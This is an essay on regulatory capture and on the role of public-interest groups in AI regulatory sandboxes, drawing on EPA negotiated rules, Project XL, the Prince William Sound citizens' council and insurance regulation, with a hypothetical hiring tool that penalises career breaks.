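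Some of them did, however. An asbestos trade association signed a limited agreement on asbestos in schools and then sued over the rule. In other cases the challengers had not taken part in the negotiations. The negotiators of a rule on cleaner petrol represented the car, oil and renewable fuel industries and environmental groups, but not the companies that carry fuel by road. The final rule made those companies liable if the fuel in their trucks failed the standard, so they sued, and EPA agreed to revise the rule. People with career breaks would be in a similar position if a union and a start-up settled a question about hiring tools without them, but they have no trade association to sue for them.

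In any case, how quickly a rule passes and whether anyone sues over it are weak evidence about capture. A rule can pass quickly and without challenge because the industry got what it wanted and nobody else could afford a lawyer. Sometimes a lawsuit is a sign that a group has kept its independence. Environmental interests were represented in the negotiations over injecting hazardous waste underground, but the Natural Resources Defense Council, a national environmental group, kept its right to sue and did so when the rule came out. The court upheld most of the rule but told EPA to reconsider its standards for salt domes, mines and caves.

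### What the negotiators thought

Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed 101 people who had worked on eight negotiated EPA rules, and 78% said the benefits of taking part exceeded the costs. They then held about 50 interviews on six ordinary rules. The difference between 85% and 76% in the table comes from this comparison and was not statistically significant. In the completed survey, participants in negotiated rules reported learning more and being more satisfied than participants in ordinary rules.

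The sample probably makes the procedure look better than it is. Seven of the eight negotiations had ended in agreement, and the researchers left out a contentious rule on protecting farmworkers from pesticides because they had trouble finding people to interview. That rule took almost seven years, and one party walked out of the talks.

Satisfaction was also uneven. EPA's own officials gave negotiation the highest ratings, and environmental groups were significantly less satisfied. Later, *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation* (Langbein, 2002) found that negotiated rules appeared more responsive to participants than ordinary ones. But both processes favoured groups with more resources, and the outcomes of negotiated rules may have been more unequal. This is what one would expect if a negotiated rule reflects the resources each side brings to the negotiation. Participants'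 satisfaction is also weak evidence against capture, since a process can please most participants and still serve the richer ones better.

### Project XL, a forerunner of the sandbox

EPA started Project XL ("excellence and leadership") in March 1995. A company, university or public body proposed an experiment at a particular site, and EPA relaxed some rules or procedures in return for better environmental results than the ordinary rules would have achieved. As in a sandbox, participants volunteered, the agency dealt with them one at a time, and both sides hoped to learn lessons for later cases.

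Unlike the AI Act, Project XL required companies to involve outsiders as a condition of entry. But EPA left each company to design the process, partly because a federal agency that sets up its own advisory committee must follow rules on public notice and membership, which would have been hard to meet for every small project. According to EPA's *Evaluation of Project XL Stakeholder Processes* (1998), only public bodies with legal authority over the permits had to sign the final agreement. Local residents and environmental groups could help draft it, but EPA could approve it without their signatures.

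*Project XL Stakeholder Involvement Evaluation* (Elliott, 2000), commissioned by EPA, drew on interviews with more than 75 people from eight projects. Over half of the sponsors had mainly shared information, and only a few had tried to reach agreement with outsiders. Sponsors often saw stakeholder involvement mainly as a way to build legitimacy for the project, not to work out its problems. In complex and potentially contentious projects, they might give a direct role to parties that could block the project and a lesser role to affected people who could not.

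EPA's project coordinators could have objected, and often wanted outsiders to have a fuller role, but they rarely pressed for more than the guidance clearly required. Most were environmental specialists with no training in running a participation process, and they saw it as the company's responsibility. An AI authority staffed by engineers and lawyers might behave similarly if it let the start-up decide how to involve the union.

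Most participants were still satisfied, even those with limited roles. Some projects interested hardly anyone outside government. The dissatisfaction came from projects where people disagreed about something important, and an outsider's role matters most in those projects.

### Intel's factory in Arizona

The most contentious example was Intel's chip factory in Chandler, near Phoenix, which had cost about $1.3 billion. Chipmakers change their processes constantly, and a review of a change could take longer than developing the product. In June 1995 Intel proposed to replace the limits on individual sources of air pollution with caps on the whole site's emissions. As long as it stayed under the caps, it could change its processes, and even build a second factory, without applying for another permit.

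A team of Intel employees, officials from every level of government and four community representatives met from January to July 1996 to draft the agreement. Intel drew the community representatives from an advisory panel it had already organised. The team met at least every two weeks, for three to six hours at a time. The officials and Intel's staff attended during working hours, while the community representatives had other jobs and received no pay for taking part. Some of the team struggled with the technical material.

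A national environmental group, which Elliott does not name, also wanted to take part. The team was prepared to give it a lesser role, but Intel required everyone to sign a confidentiality agreement. The group's representative refused, which effectively ended its participation.

Two outside organisations then wrote to EPA to object. In July 1996 NRDC complained that nobody had produced evidence that the caps would improve on ordinary regulation. In 1993 all but one of the country's chip factories had reported emissions of inorganic hazardous pollutants below the cap Intel proposed. NRDC also argued that the caps would hardly restrict the existing factory because they left room for another that hadn't been built yet.

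In its reply, EPA objected to comparing other factories' actual emissions with Intel's legal maximum. It considered Intel's caps stricter because they covered the whole site, including any second factory. It added that Intel could emit 20 tons a year of all hazardous air pollutants combined, while the law would have allowed 25 before stricter rules applied. Both sides had a point, but the figures measured different things, and a proper comparison would have required the independent analysis that NRDC was asking for.

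The Southwest Network for Environmental and Economic Justice, writing at the request of local residents, made a similar complaint. Intel's old permit allowed the factory to emit 25 pounds of phosphine, a very toxic gas, each year, while the draft allowed five tons, 400 times as much. The network also objected that the committee included no workers and had no technical adviser of its own, though EPA maintained that Intel's production workers had had many opportunities to contribute.

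Its most serious objection was that outsiders couldn't check the emissions. Intel would calculate its emissions of hazardous pollutants from the chemicals it used and from "emission factors", estimates of how much of each chemical escapes, and it treated this information as confidential. EPA answered that state and federal regulators, and others bound by secrecy, had reviewed how Intel developed the factors and were satisfied with the method. This may well have been true, but anyone who suspected the regulators of being too close to Intel had to take their word for it.

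The parties signed the agreement in November 1996. The emission caps were legally enforceable as part of Intel's air permit. Intel's five-year commitments on matters such as saving water and recycling waste were not enforceable, as EPA (1996) acknowledged in the agreement's terms. If Intel fell too far behind, a majority of the parties could renegotiate the targets after hearing from the community panel. NRDC had wanted the panel itself to be a party to changes in the agreement.

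### After the agreement

The team continued to meet every quarter and reviewed Intel's reports before publication. Its members unanimously lowered the factory's water reuse target from 100% to 95% because of technical difficulties. But Intel decided alone to switch from arsenic to arsine, a toxic gas, in one of its processes, and explained the decision afterwards. The members accepted the change once they had the information, and most didn't think it put the public in great danger. One of them concluded that Intel would probably do whatever it considered necessary, whether or not the group objected.

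In November 2001 Intel, the public authorities, local residents and the Gila River Indian Community negotiated a renewal of the agreement. According to EPA's *Renewal of Final Project Agreement* (2001), the renewed agreement lowered the phosphine cap from five tons a year to one and capped arsine at 14 pounds. It raised the cap on volatile organic compounds, which contribute to smog, from 40 tons to 49 to leave room for expansion. The critics would have wanted the lower phosphine cap, but EPA didn't attribute it to them, and Intel may simply have found that it needed less. EPA later stopped taking proposals for Project XL.

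By that time, as the national organisations had feared, other companies in the area had asked local regulators for the same flexibility without going through the process. Many of the participants strongly objected. Local residents could judge whether the deal was good for Chandler but had little reason to consider what it would mean for factories in other states.

The hiring start-up could easily repeat most of this. It would probably choose sympathetic employees or customers to speak for applicants, hold long meetings on statistics that these representatives could not follow, and treat the scoring data as secret. If it later changed the tool to use a new kind of data, it might tell the group afterwards. EPA responded to one of the critics' complaints by providing limited funds for technical help to local participants in XL projects.

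### The citizens' council in Prince William Sound

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil into Alaska's Prince William Sound. Tankers had been leaving the terminal at Valdez for almost 12 years without a disaster of this kind, and precautions had slackened. In the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, Congress listed "complacency" in the industry and among the officials who monitored it as one of the causes. Such complacency resembles capture, but Carpenter and Moss's definition also requires evidence that the industry set out to produce it.

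Section 5002 of the act provides for two citizens' councils, one for Prince William Sound and one for Cook Inlet, a bay further west. Congress took the idea partly from the Sullom Voe oil terminal in Shetland, where local people had a say in how it was run. Residents of Prince William Sound had already set up their own council. The act lets such a group take the place of an official council if the Coast Guard certifies every year that it represents the communities and serves the purposes of the act.

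The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council is a non-profit organisation whose members are about 18 organisations, including towns, Alaska Native groups, fishing and fish-farming associations, and environmental and tourism groups. Each member chooses its own representative on the board, so people whose income depends on clean water choose who speaks for them. A fisherman who thinks his representative has become too lenient with the tanker companies can complain at the next meeting of his association.

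The money comes from Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which runs the pipeline and the Valdez terminal for the oil companies. In a 1990 contract, Alyeska agreed to pay the council $2 million a year. The two sides periodically adjust the amount, which has since risen well above $3 million. The contract gives Alyeska no control over how the council operates and lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline. Unlike the English water companies, which could end their challenge groups' role, Alyeska can't dismiss the council. The industry can still bargain hard over the budget, and the Coast Guard could refuse to certify the council.

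The contract also gives the council access to Alyeska's facilities. Its staff and hired experts watch spill drills, comment on response plans and do their own research. Section 5002 requires federal agencies to consult the council before making important decisions on the terminal's permits. The council can't veto anything, but a company that rejects or substantially changes a recommendation must give its reasons in writing within five days.

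The council's own experts made a difference in a dispute over air pollution. In the early 1990s Alyeska attributed only a small part of the benzene in Valdez's air to its terminal, where vapours escaped as tankers took on oil. The council hired scientists, who concluded that most of the benzene came from the terminal. EPA later required controls on the vapours, and Alyeska installed them in 1998. Without its own scientists, the council might have accepted Alyeska's study.

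The dispute over tugs went more smoothly. The council, the shipping companies and the government jointly paid for and supervised a study of tanker risks in the mid-1990s. More powerful tugs began escorting tankers a few years later. George Busenberg, a political scientist, compared the two disputes and found that rival studies deepened the mistrust over air pollution, while the joint study gave everyone evidence they could accept. The council also helped install a radar that detects ice near the shipping lanes, a useful precaution because the Exxon Valdez had left its lane to avoid ice.

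Other advice has been less successful. The council opposes the use of dispersants, chemicals that break up an oil slick, because it considers the evidence for using them in cold water too weak, but the government's spill plans still allow officials to approve them. When Alyeska changed the contractor for its escort tugs in 2018, the council wanted tankers to sail only in weather in which the new crews had trained, but the existing weather limits stayed in place.

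The council seems to have remained independent for more than 30 years, even though the industry funds it. In 2023 it published a critical review of safety at the terminal, which it had commissioned after people who worked there brought it their concerns. It is harder to establish whether the council has prevented spills. The Sound has had no comparable disaster since 1989, but the 1990 act also phased in double-hulled tankers, and Alaska now ships far less oil than it did then.

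### Where cooperation holds

The council has advantages that few groups could reproduce elsewhere. *Empowering Stakeholders* (Seidenfeld, 2000) argued that collaboration can support flexible regulation only under limited conditions, chiefly when the issues are local and the groups are willing to cooperate. *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice*, a review of 137 cases, found that success depends on earlier conflict between the parties, their incentives to take part, and differences in their power and resources.

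Prince William Sound meets the first of Seidenfeld's conditions very well. The same ships pass the same towns every week, and the people at risk know each other and already have associations. They can see many of the results, and they expect to deal with Alyeska for as long as it pumps oil. They also suffer the consequences of a bad bargain. Chandler's residents were in a similar position, but their deal set a precedent for factories elsewhere. Negotiated rules apply to the whole country, so the committee's members are usually national organisations, and companies without a seat may discover a problem only after the rule is published.

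An AI system sold in many countries has no such community around it. Women with career breaks in Portugal and Finland may never know that the same hiring tool scored them, and they share no harbour or factory where they might meet. The length of career breaks also differs between countries. Many Czech mothers stay at home for about three years after a birth, while Dutch mothers tend to return to work much sooner. A penalty for breaks longer than two years would hardly affect the Dutch mothers but could exclude many of the Czech ones. If the start-up chose a Dutch sandbox, a Dutch union could agree to that threshold in good faith.

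Some uses of AI are local, though. A hospital might test a system that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first, or a city might test one that selects benefit claims for investigation. The nurses, patients or claimants are in one place, often already have organisations, and can compare what officials tell them with what they see themselves. The hiring tool also becomes more local if one large employer tests it on its own vacancies while its union monitors the test. An agreement reached there could be fair for that employer, but it would be a mistake to apply it to every company that later buys the tool.

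Seidenfeld's second condition causes a different problem. A women's organisation may believe that an employer should never count a career break against anyone, while the start-up regards recent experience as a real qualification. The two might not be able to cooperate. If the authority invites only groups willing to compromise, the talks will go better, but it will exclude the people most likely to notice that the officials have moved towards the start-up's view. The Alaskan council avoided this choice because its member organisations send their own representatives, however awkward, and it can keep working without anyone having to reach an agreement.

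### Suing without a seat

Groups that refuse to cooperate, or aren't invited to, can still enforce US environmental law by suing polluters. Congress first allowed these citizen suits in the Clean Air Act of 1970 and later added them to most major environmental laws. A group that finds a violation usually gives the polluter, EPA and the state 60 days' notice before suing. If the government is already pursuing the case diligently, the group can't bring its own. Otherwise, it can ask a court to stop the violation and impose penalties. The penalties go to the US Treasury, but the court can order the polluter to pay the group's legal costs.

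Citizen suits work best under the Clean Water Act, because companies must measure their discharges and file public reports. A group can compare the reported figures with the permit limits, and the reports alone may be enough to prove the case. Because the group doesn't negotiate with the company, it avoids confidentiality agreements and the risk of becoming sympathetic to the company's engineers. However, it usually acts after the damage has begun, and it can do little about harmful practices that the permit allows.

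A suit can also succeed while others are still negotiating. After EPA rejected Pennsylvania's water standards, the state began negotiating new ones with the affected groups. Coglianese reports that the Raymond Proffitt Foundation, a local advocacy group, nevertheless continued a suit to make EPA set federal standards. A month after the talks should have ended, the state still had no final standards, and the judge ordered EPA to set its own "immediately and without further delay".

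Public interest groups can sometimes gain a formal role by threatening to sue. Intel's factories in Oregon had emitted fluorides for years without the required permit limits, and two environmental groups, Neighbors for Clean Air and the Northwest Environmental Defense Center, threatened a lawsuit. Intel negotiated with them, and its *Good Neighbor Agreement* (2015) names both as parties. The groups could offer not to sue in return for an agreement. In Arizona, by contrast, the community representatives came from a panel that Intel had set up, and outside critics could only write letters.

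This kind of suit depends on a clear limit and public data, and the hiring sandbox has neither. Part of the officials' job is to decide what gap in scores is acceptable, and the start-up keeps the measurements private. The EU's 2020 directive on representative actions, which now also covers breaches of the AI Act, is a partial equivalent. It lets approved consumer organisations ask a court to stop a company from breaking the law in a way that harms consumers, and a sandbox participant's protection from fines doesn't obviously prevent such an order. A rejected job applicant probably isn't a consumer in this sense, so the directive would be more useful against a tool that scores people for loans. Even then, the organisation would have to find out what the tool does, and the best evidence might be in an exit report that the company has declined to publish.

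## How the outside group can be captured or used for show

A group with a seat in the hiring sandbox would at least learn what the tool does. But its presence would also help the start-up and the officials, who could defend a decision more easily if a union had accepted it. They could win that acceptance by treating applicants better, but there are easier ways.

### Co-optation

The sociologist Philip Selznick described one way an outside group can be captured or used for show in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government set up in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor farming region. Its leaders promised to work closely with local people. Selznick called the result co-optation, meaning that an organisation brings outsiders into its decision-making to ward off threats to itself.

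Some of this was mostly for appearance. Farmers in local associations helped run the agency's fertiliser programme but had little say over policy. The agency did give away real power, however, by running its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges, which were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby for better-off farmers. The agency's own farm experts came to share the lobby's outlook, and under their influence the agency bought less land around its reservoirs for public use.

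A weak union in the hiring sandbox might end up explaining the officials' decisions to its own angry members. A strong union might instead capture the regulator, persuading officials to protect its members' seniority at the expense of women returning to work. Selznick studied only one agency, so he could explain how co-optation works but not how common it is.

### Choosing and paying the critics

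Whoever chooses the outside participants can choose agreeable ones. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of US state insurance regulators, picks its own consumer representatives. According to ThinkAdvisor's *LTCI Watch* (2015), it chooses them from self-described consumer advocacy groups and other groups. It pays the expenses of representatives who need help, and those who want to stay financially independent can take part without its money.

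Officials may pick agreeable people without meaning to. An authority would probably look for somebody polite and well prepared who knows the AI Act, and see a group that had campaigned against sandboxes as a poor fit. A group's funding can also limit the subjects on which it can represent the public. One NAIC representative came from the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud, which Insurance Journal's *Consumer Advisors See Pros and Cons to Internet* (2009) describes as industry-supported. The coalition could speak for honest customers on fraud, since they pay for it through their premiums, but it would be a less convincing judge of whether insurers reject too many valid claims.

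The NAIC also budgeted only $120,000 for consumer participation, less than one industry lobbyist's salary, according to the consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum in PropertyCasualty360's *Consumer Rep Complains He's Outgunned by Insurers* (2009). PropertyCasualty360's *A Seat at the Table* (2010) reports that Birnbaum counted over a thousand industry representatives at the NAIC, many of them former regulators. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor whom the NAIC funded as a consumer representative, said that consumers might seem well represented at its meetings, but most of their representatives had other jobs and could do little between meetings. Birnbaum and Schwarcz were asking for more support, so they had reason to stress the imbalance, but a few volunteers would still be unlikely to keep up with a thousand paid staff.

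The NAIC's money evidently didn't stop Schwarcz from criticizing it. Schwarcz (2011) testified to the US Senate that the NAIC had only recently begun work on disclosure in home and car insurance, after years of consumer pressure, and that it refused to publish data on insurers' conduct. But a professor has a salary from elsewhere. A charity that paid two of its five employees from a sandbox authority's grant would find it harder to testify against that authority.

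Civil society groups that work on AI have several sources of money:

- Members' dues pay for most of what trade unions do, which makes unions hard to buy but ties them to the people who already belong.
- Foundations pay for much of the specialist work. The Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the European AI & Society Fund has pooled several foundations' money for European groups since 2020. In October 2025, ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years for work on AI and the public interest.
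- Some large donors made their money in technology. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of work on AI risk. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic.
- Technology companies also give directly. The Center for Democracy and Technology, whose European office supplied a co-chair of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, accepts money from them as well as from foundations.

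These examples don't establish how much of the field's money comes from each source. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, argue that groups need sustainable resources to stay independent, but they don't give figures or suggest who should pay. Even a donor with no stake in AI influences what a group works on. If a foundation cares mainly about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, its grants will pay for analysts who study those models, and probably not for one who can test a hiring tool.

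### Who counts as a public interest group?

In *Responsive Regulation*, even a group with private interests can qualify as the outside group. For example, car rental companies can act as a check on car makers. For the hiring tool, the equivalent would be the employers who buy it.

Car rental companies suit the role because a breakdown harms both them and the driver. Employers and rejected applicants don't share losses in this way. Suppose 200 people apply for ten jobs, 20 are suitable, and the tool rejects five of the suitable applicants because of career breaks. The employer can still fill all ten jobs with suitable people and may never notice. It would care if it expected to lose a discrimination case, so it might insist on good records and legal advice. But it has little reason to check whether the tool penalizes career breaks if nobody else can prove it.

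| Group | What it could contribute on the hiring tool | Where its interests may differ from applicants' |
|---|---|---|
| Trade union | Knowledge of how employers hire, and experience of negotiating with them | Most members already have jobs |
| Disability organisation | Experience of career breaks caused by illness and of tests that some people can't complete | Might settle for an exception for sick leave that leaves out parents |
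| Employer that buys the tool | Records of how well the people it hired did | Loses little when the tool rejects a good applicant |
| Rival developer | Technical skill and a motive to find faults | Wants to delay the start-up, and may use the same penalty itself |
| University or research institute | Statistical skill | May need the company's data for later work, and doesn't answer to applicants |

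An authority could reduce these gaps by inviting two groups whose interests differ, such as a union and a disability organisation. Including a group whose members bear the harm, even if they are few, would also help. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that a whole population can share an interest while only a minority faces a threat to it, so the majority may not notice the threat. For example, nearly everybody wants employers to judge them fairly, but most applicants have no long career break and would see nothing wrong with the tool.

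### Thinking like an insider

Cohen and Suzor name a lack of technical expertise and money as common barriers for civil society groups. In the sandbox, these barriers would also affect what the union believed about the tool. If its representative had no analyst to explain why the tool gives recent experience so much weight, she would ask the start-up's engineers. They might answer honestly, but everything she learned about the tool would come from the people she was supposed to check.

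She may also change her mind just by taking part. Edelman (1975), in *The Language of Participation and the Language of Resistance*, argued that taking part in formal decisions leads people to accept the dominant values of the organisation they have joined. After the Second World War, German laws gave workers' representatives a role in managing companies. Many people expected radical change, but according to Edelman the representatives instead became sensitive to the managers' financial problems.

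Edelman gave this example in a single sentence, relying on earlier research, and later evidence partly fits it. In a 2021 study, the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies that had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards with similar companies that didn't. The seats hardly affected wages, and the companies that had them invested more. The worker representatives may have adopted the managers' outlook, or they may have rightly judged that investment would protect jobs.

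It would be just as hard to judge the union's representative. After six months she might say that removing the penalty for career breaks would make the tool useless for jobs where the rules change every year. She could be right, and her change of mind would then be the kind of learning that Ayres and Braithwaite want. As with the officials, someone who had never met the engineers could check her judgement against the same results.

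Like the officials, the group's representative might hope for a job at an AI company. *Responsive Regulation* adds that activists are sometimes captured by outside interests such as a political party, or use their position to enter politics. A representative with political ambitions might prefer a public fight to a good settlement.

### Symbols and signatures

In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), the political scientist Murray Edelman distinguished an interest in resources from an interest in symbols, which reassure a group that someone is dealing with a threat. He argued that symbols matter more in politics than political scientists recognised. For example, *Responsive Regulation* describes people who were satisfied when a new law passed, although ten years later nobody had enforced it.

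For the union, the seat could be such a symbol. Its leaders could tell members that they now had a voice in how AI is regulated, and might cancel a campaign against the tool. In his 1975 paper, Edelman argued that real power lies with those who have influence outside formal proceedings, through expertise, favours or shared values. Poor people mostly lack these means but can cause disruption, and he thought they give up this source of power when they accept official procedures.

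Edelman's argument underrates formal procedures that come with legal rights. US consumer advocates have probably lowered utilities' returns through formal hearings. But the union in the sandbox would lack the advocates' power to make anyone answer, so the argument applies more strongly to it. Edelman also conceded that authorities learn from discussion how much people will put up with, which may restrain them. So the officials might learn from the union's anger even if they rejected its arguments.

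Ayres and Braithwaite saw legitimation as one of tripartism's strengths. *Responsive Regulation* draws on European political scientists who studied industrial agreements. The union explains the deal to workers with one set of arguments and the industry association explains it to companies with another, so both sides are more likely to keep to it. In the hiring project, the union could tell its members that it got the penalty for career breaks halved, while the start-up told employers that a union had agreed to its tool. Both statements would be true, but an applicant would not learn from either that a penalty remained.

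The union's signature might also cover less than people assume. It would apply only to one version of the tool and the tests the union saw, and women outside the union never authorised it to agree on their behalf. Cohen and Suzor report that consultations on AI systems are often limited to separate components, such as the user interface, and that companies decide which questions are open. The union might therefore have been consulted only about the wording of the rejection letter, while the start-up's brochure said it had developed the tool "with" the union.

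### Adding facts as well as objections

A group can make itself harder to ignore by supplying evidence that officials don't have. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measured who supplies evidence when US federal agencies ask for comments on AI. It covered 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies, all of which were closely related to AI and had led to a government response. These drew 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, near-identical copies from mass campaigns, and supplementary attachments.

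They used a language model to extract every source that a comment cited, and checked the model's accuracy against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, and sorted the commenters into six types. Because longer comments cite more sources, they compared commenters on the basis of comments of equal length. They also allowed for differences between organisations and between the rules people were commenting on.

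| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length | Research articles cited, compared with business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | About 8 times |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

A business comment of average length cited about four sources, while a civil society comment of the same length cited about nine. Civil society groups cited more of every kind of source, including about twice as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with information. They describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options presented to officials, and companies as "issue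 advocates", who narrow it.

The counts are more convincing than these labels. Tran and colleagues didn't analyse what each citation was for, and a group can cite nine papers that all support the same policy. Some outside groups also rely heavily on their own work. 38 organisations, 5% of those studied, made 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of the 38 were civil society groups. Companies may also leave the citing to their trade associations, which used legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate.

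The results are harder to apply to a sandbox, where the most important evidence is the company's own test data. Still, the union could bring evidence the start-up has little reason to look for, such as studies of how people perform after a career break and court rulings on indirect discrimination. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

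Some useful facts aren't in any publication. The president of a residents' council in an American nursing home told Braithwaite that "you have to live it in order to see it". A woman who has returned to work could explain that she did a charity's accounts unpaid during her career break, and that the application form had no box for it. The tool would then be penalising her partly because of the form, a cause the officials and engineers might never have considered. The short comments that Tran and colleagues left out came mostly from individuals, so their method would probably miss evidence like hers.

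### Telling control from legitimation

An authority could publish records that help outsiders judge whether the group has any influence, but each of them can mislead.

The most direct evidence of the group's influence is a decision that changed after it objected. But a start-up that expected an objection could propose a 15-point penalty for career breaks while planning to accept eight. The union would seem to have won a concession, even though applicants would face the penalty the start-up had always intended. An official reply is weaker evidence. In a 2026 study summarised by Tran and colleagues, Alexander Love analysed 854 US federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they were rejecting, which helps a rule survive in court.

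Published dissents show that the group can disagree in public. A group that publishes one in every project may be independent, or it may be losing every argument and have no other outlet. An authority could cite the dissents as proof of its openness while ignoring them. Checking whether the authority later changed its advice to other companies on the disputed points would be more informative.

A record of refused requests for information would show only what the group had asked to see. The NAIC's refusal to publish insurers' data was visible because people had asked for the data. If the union had no analyst, it might never ask for the scores of equally qualified applicants, and its record would show no refusals. It might also stop asking after its first few requests were refused.

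Stopped projects are striking but rare, and a good outside group might make them rarer by getting faults fixed early. An authority might also stop only hopeless projects that it would have ended anyway. A start-up whose project the authority stopped could still leave the sandbox, finish its conformity assessment and sell the tool, so anyone counting stopped projects should also check what happened to the products.

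If an authority reappoints nine of ten representatives who never dissented but only one of five who did, it is probably getting rid of its critics. With so few people, though, chance or fixed terms could explain part of the difference. Even if the authority reappoints everyone, representatives may be softening their criticism, as one chair of an English water company's challenge group admitted doing to keep the group alive.

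If the union raises few objections, the start-ups may be preparing better because they expect it to check their plans, or the union may have become docile. To find out which, an independent reviewer could examine the test plans as first submitted, before the union commented on them. Suppose the reviewer found 12 serious faults in ten plans submitted before the union joined the scheme, and three in ten plans submitted afterwards. The union's presence would then probably be deterring bad plans, leaving it little to object to. If the reviewer instead found 11 serious faults in the later plans and the union had objected to two, the union would be missing most of them or letting them pass.

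## How to design the role when firms join by choice

Checks like these are useful only if companies join the sandbox. Ayres and Braithwaite didn't face this problem, because the factories and nursing homes in their examples were already subject to the regulator. The hiring start-up can avoid a demanding public interest group by staying out. It could read the AI Act, hire a consultant, finish its conformity assessment and sell the tool without a union seeing a test result.

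### The firm's decision to join

A firm will join if the sandbox offers a better balance of benefits and drawbacks than the ordinary route. The sandbox's drawbacks include the staff time it takes, the risk that an outsider leaks a secret, and the trouble of dealing with objections.

To take some invented numbers, suppose the sandbox is worth 10 more to the start-up than the ordinary route before anyone adds outsiders. A leak would cost the start-up 100, and each outsider has a 1% chance of leaking. Each outsider then adds an expected cost of 1, so five outsiders leave the start-up a gain of 5 and ten leave it none. (Strictly, ten leave about 0.4, because a secret can leak only once.)

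Responding to objections costs some firms more than others. Suppose an honest start-up spends 1 on answering the outsiders' questions, while one hiding an unfair penalty would have to spend 7 on removing it. With five outsiders, the honest start-up gains 4, but the other would lose 2 by joining, so it stays away. The projects in the sandbox would then look fair, while the tool that most needed scrutiny would be sold through the ordinary route.

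There is little evidence on how real firms would respond to outside groups. *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026), by the Datasphere Initiative, a think tank that promotes sandboxes, draws on consultations with companies, lawyers and officials. It lists firms' common concerns, including confidentiality, intellectual property, liability, doubts about the benefits, rigid oversight and slow reviews. Outside groups aren't on the list, but few companies are likely to have worked with one in a sandbox.

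The start-up's gain depends on what the authority changes:

| Change to the invented example | Gain with five outsiders | Gain with ten outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| Benefit rises from 10 to 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Penalties halve the risk of a leak | 7.5 | 5 |
| Only two of the outsiders see secrets | 8 | 8 |

An authority can make joining more attractive with money or better service. Singapore offered to pay up to half of the eligible costs in its sandbox for privacy technology, and six European health start-ups shared €180,000 in a programme that helped them access data. But clear legal answers may be enough. According to the Datasphere Initiative, Brazil's data protection authority offered neither money nor computing infrastructure for its AI sandbox and still attracted 17 applicants, of which it chose three.

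The easiest benefit for an authority to offer firms is a lenient reading of the law. If it admits five outsiders to the sandbox and in return is less strict about how a firm's hiring tool treats career breaks, job applicants may end up worse off than before.

Strict enforcement outside the sandbox makes joining more attractive without this danger, since protection from fines is worth little to a firm that doesn't expect one. Until the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools in December 2027, firms that stay out of the sandbox face very few requirements, so authorities may find it hard to insist on a strong role for public interest participants.

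Penalties for leaks probably help less than the table suggests. A charity could rarely pay for the damage, and a penalty large enough to worry a union might also stop it from publishing a legitimate objection. Letting only two people see the start-up's secrets reassures it more, but makes it harder for the members those two people represent to check their work.

A legislature could also make the sandbox compulsory for every tool that ranks job applicants. The number of public interest participants would then no longer affect whether firms join, but firms forced to take part may disclose as little as possible, and an authority used to a dozen projects might face hundreds. A milder option is to give the same participants a right to test hiring tools that never entered a sandbox. Joining would then bring a firm little extra scrutiny, and a firm with something to hide would no longer be protected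 by staying out.

A single country has less freedom than these numbers imply, because the start-up could instead apply to a neighbouring country whose sandbox admits no outsiders. A role for outsiders would therefore be safer in the EU's common rules than in national ones.

### A role for each stage of the hiring project

Suppose the national parliament appoints a standing panel for three-year terms and pays it from public funds, so that neither the start-up nor the sandbox authority can dismiss it. The panel includes a trade unionist, a statistician, and members from a women's organisation and a disability organisation. For each project, the statistician and one other member read the confidential documents. The other members see only information that the authority could publish.

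When selecting firms, the authority might admit only those that share one view of career breaks. The European Commission's December 2025 draft of the sandbox rules, which may differ from the adopted version, lets authorities favour particular sectors each year. It also directs them to consider how much they could learn from a project and whether it is economically viable. The panel would advise on the year's priorities before applications opened, then comment on a one-page public summary from each applicant. The panel might point out, for example, that none of the proposed tools ignores career breaks. The authority would have to reply in writing but could still choose whichever firms it liked.

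The test plan matters most, because it determines what evidence will exist. If the start-up proposes to compare only the average scores of men and women, nobody will learn how the tool treats career breaks. The panel would therefore have the right to add one test, such as sending the tool pairs of applications that differ only in a career break, and the authority could refuse only in writing. A limit of one test keeps the delay short and makes the panel choose the test it cares about most. The right would also have to cover later changes to the plan, or the start-up and the authority could agree to drop the panel's test.

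During testing, officials who want the project to succeed may treat a bad result as a minor early problem. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could count. But officials who have come to think of the penalty as "recency weighting" are unlikely to record it as an incident. The draft also requires the plan to include an incident procedure only where one seems necessary. The panel's two readers would get the incident record within days and could ask for a suspension, and the authority would have to decide within a week. According to The Brussels Times, the EU member states' December 2026 recommendation on sandboxes already calls for procedures to end tests that could cause harm, so the panel's request could be part of them.

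Some problems appear only when people use a tool. In the UK medicines regulator's sandbox for medical AI, tests in real working conditions showed that some users relied too heavily on the AI's output, the Datasphere Initiative reports. Recruiters might rely too heavily on an AI's shortlist in the same way. Panel members could check by talking to recruiters, without reading any of the start-up's secrets.

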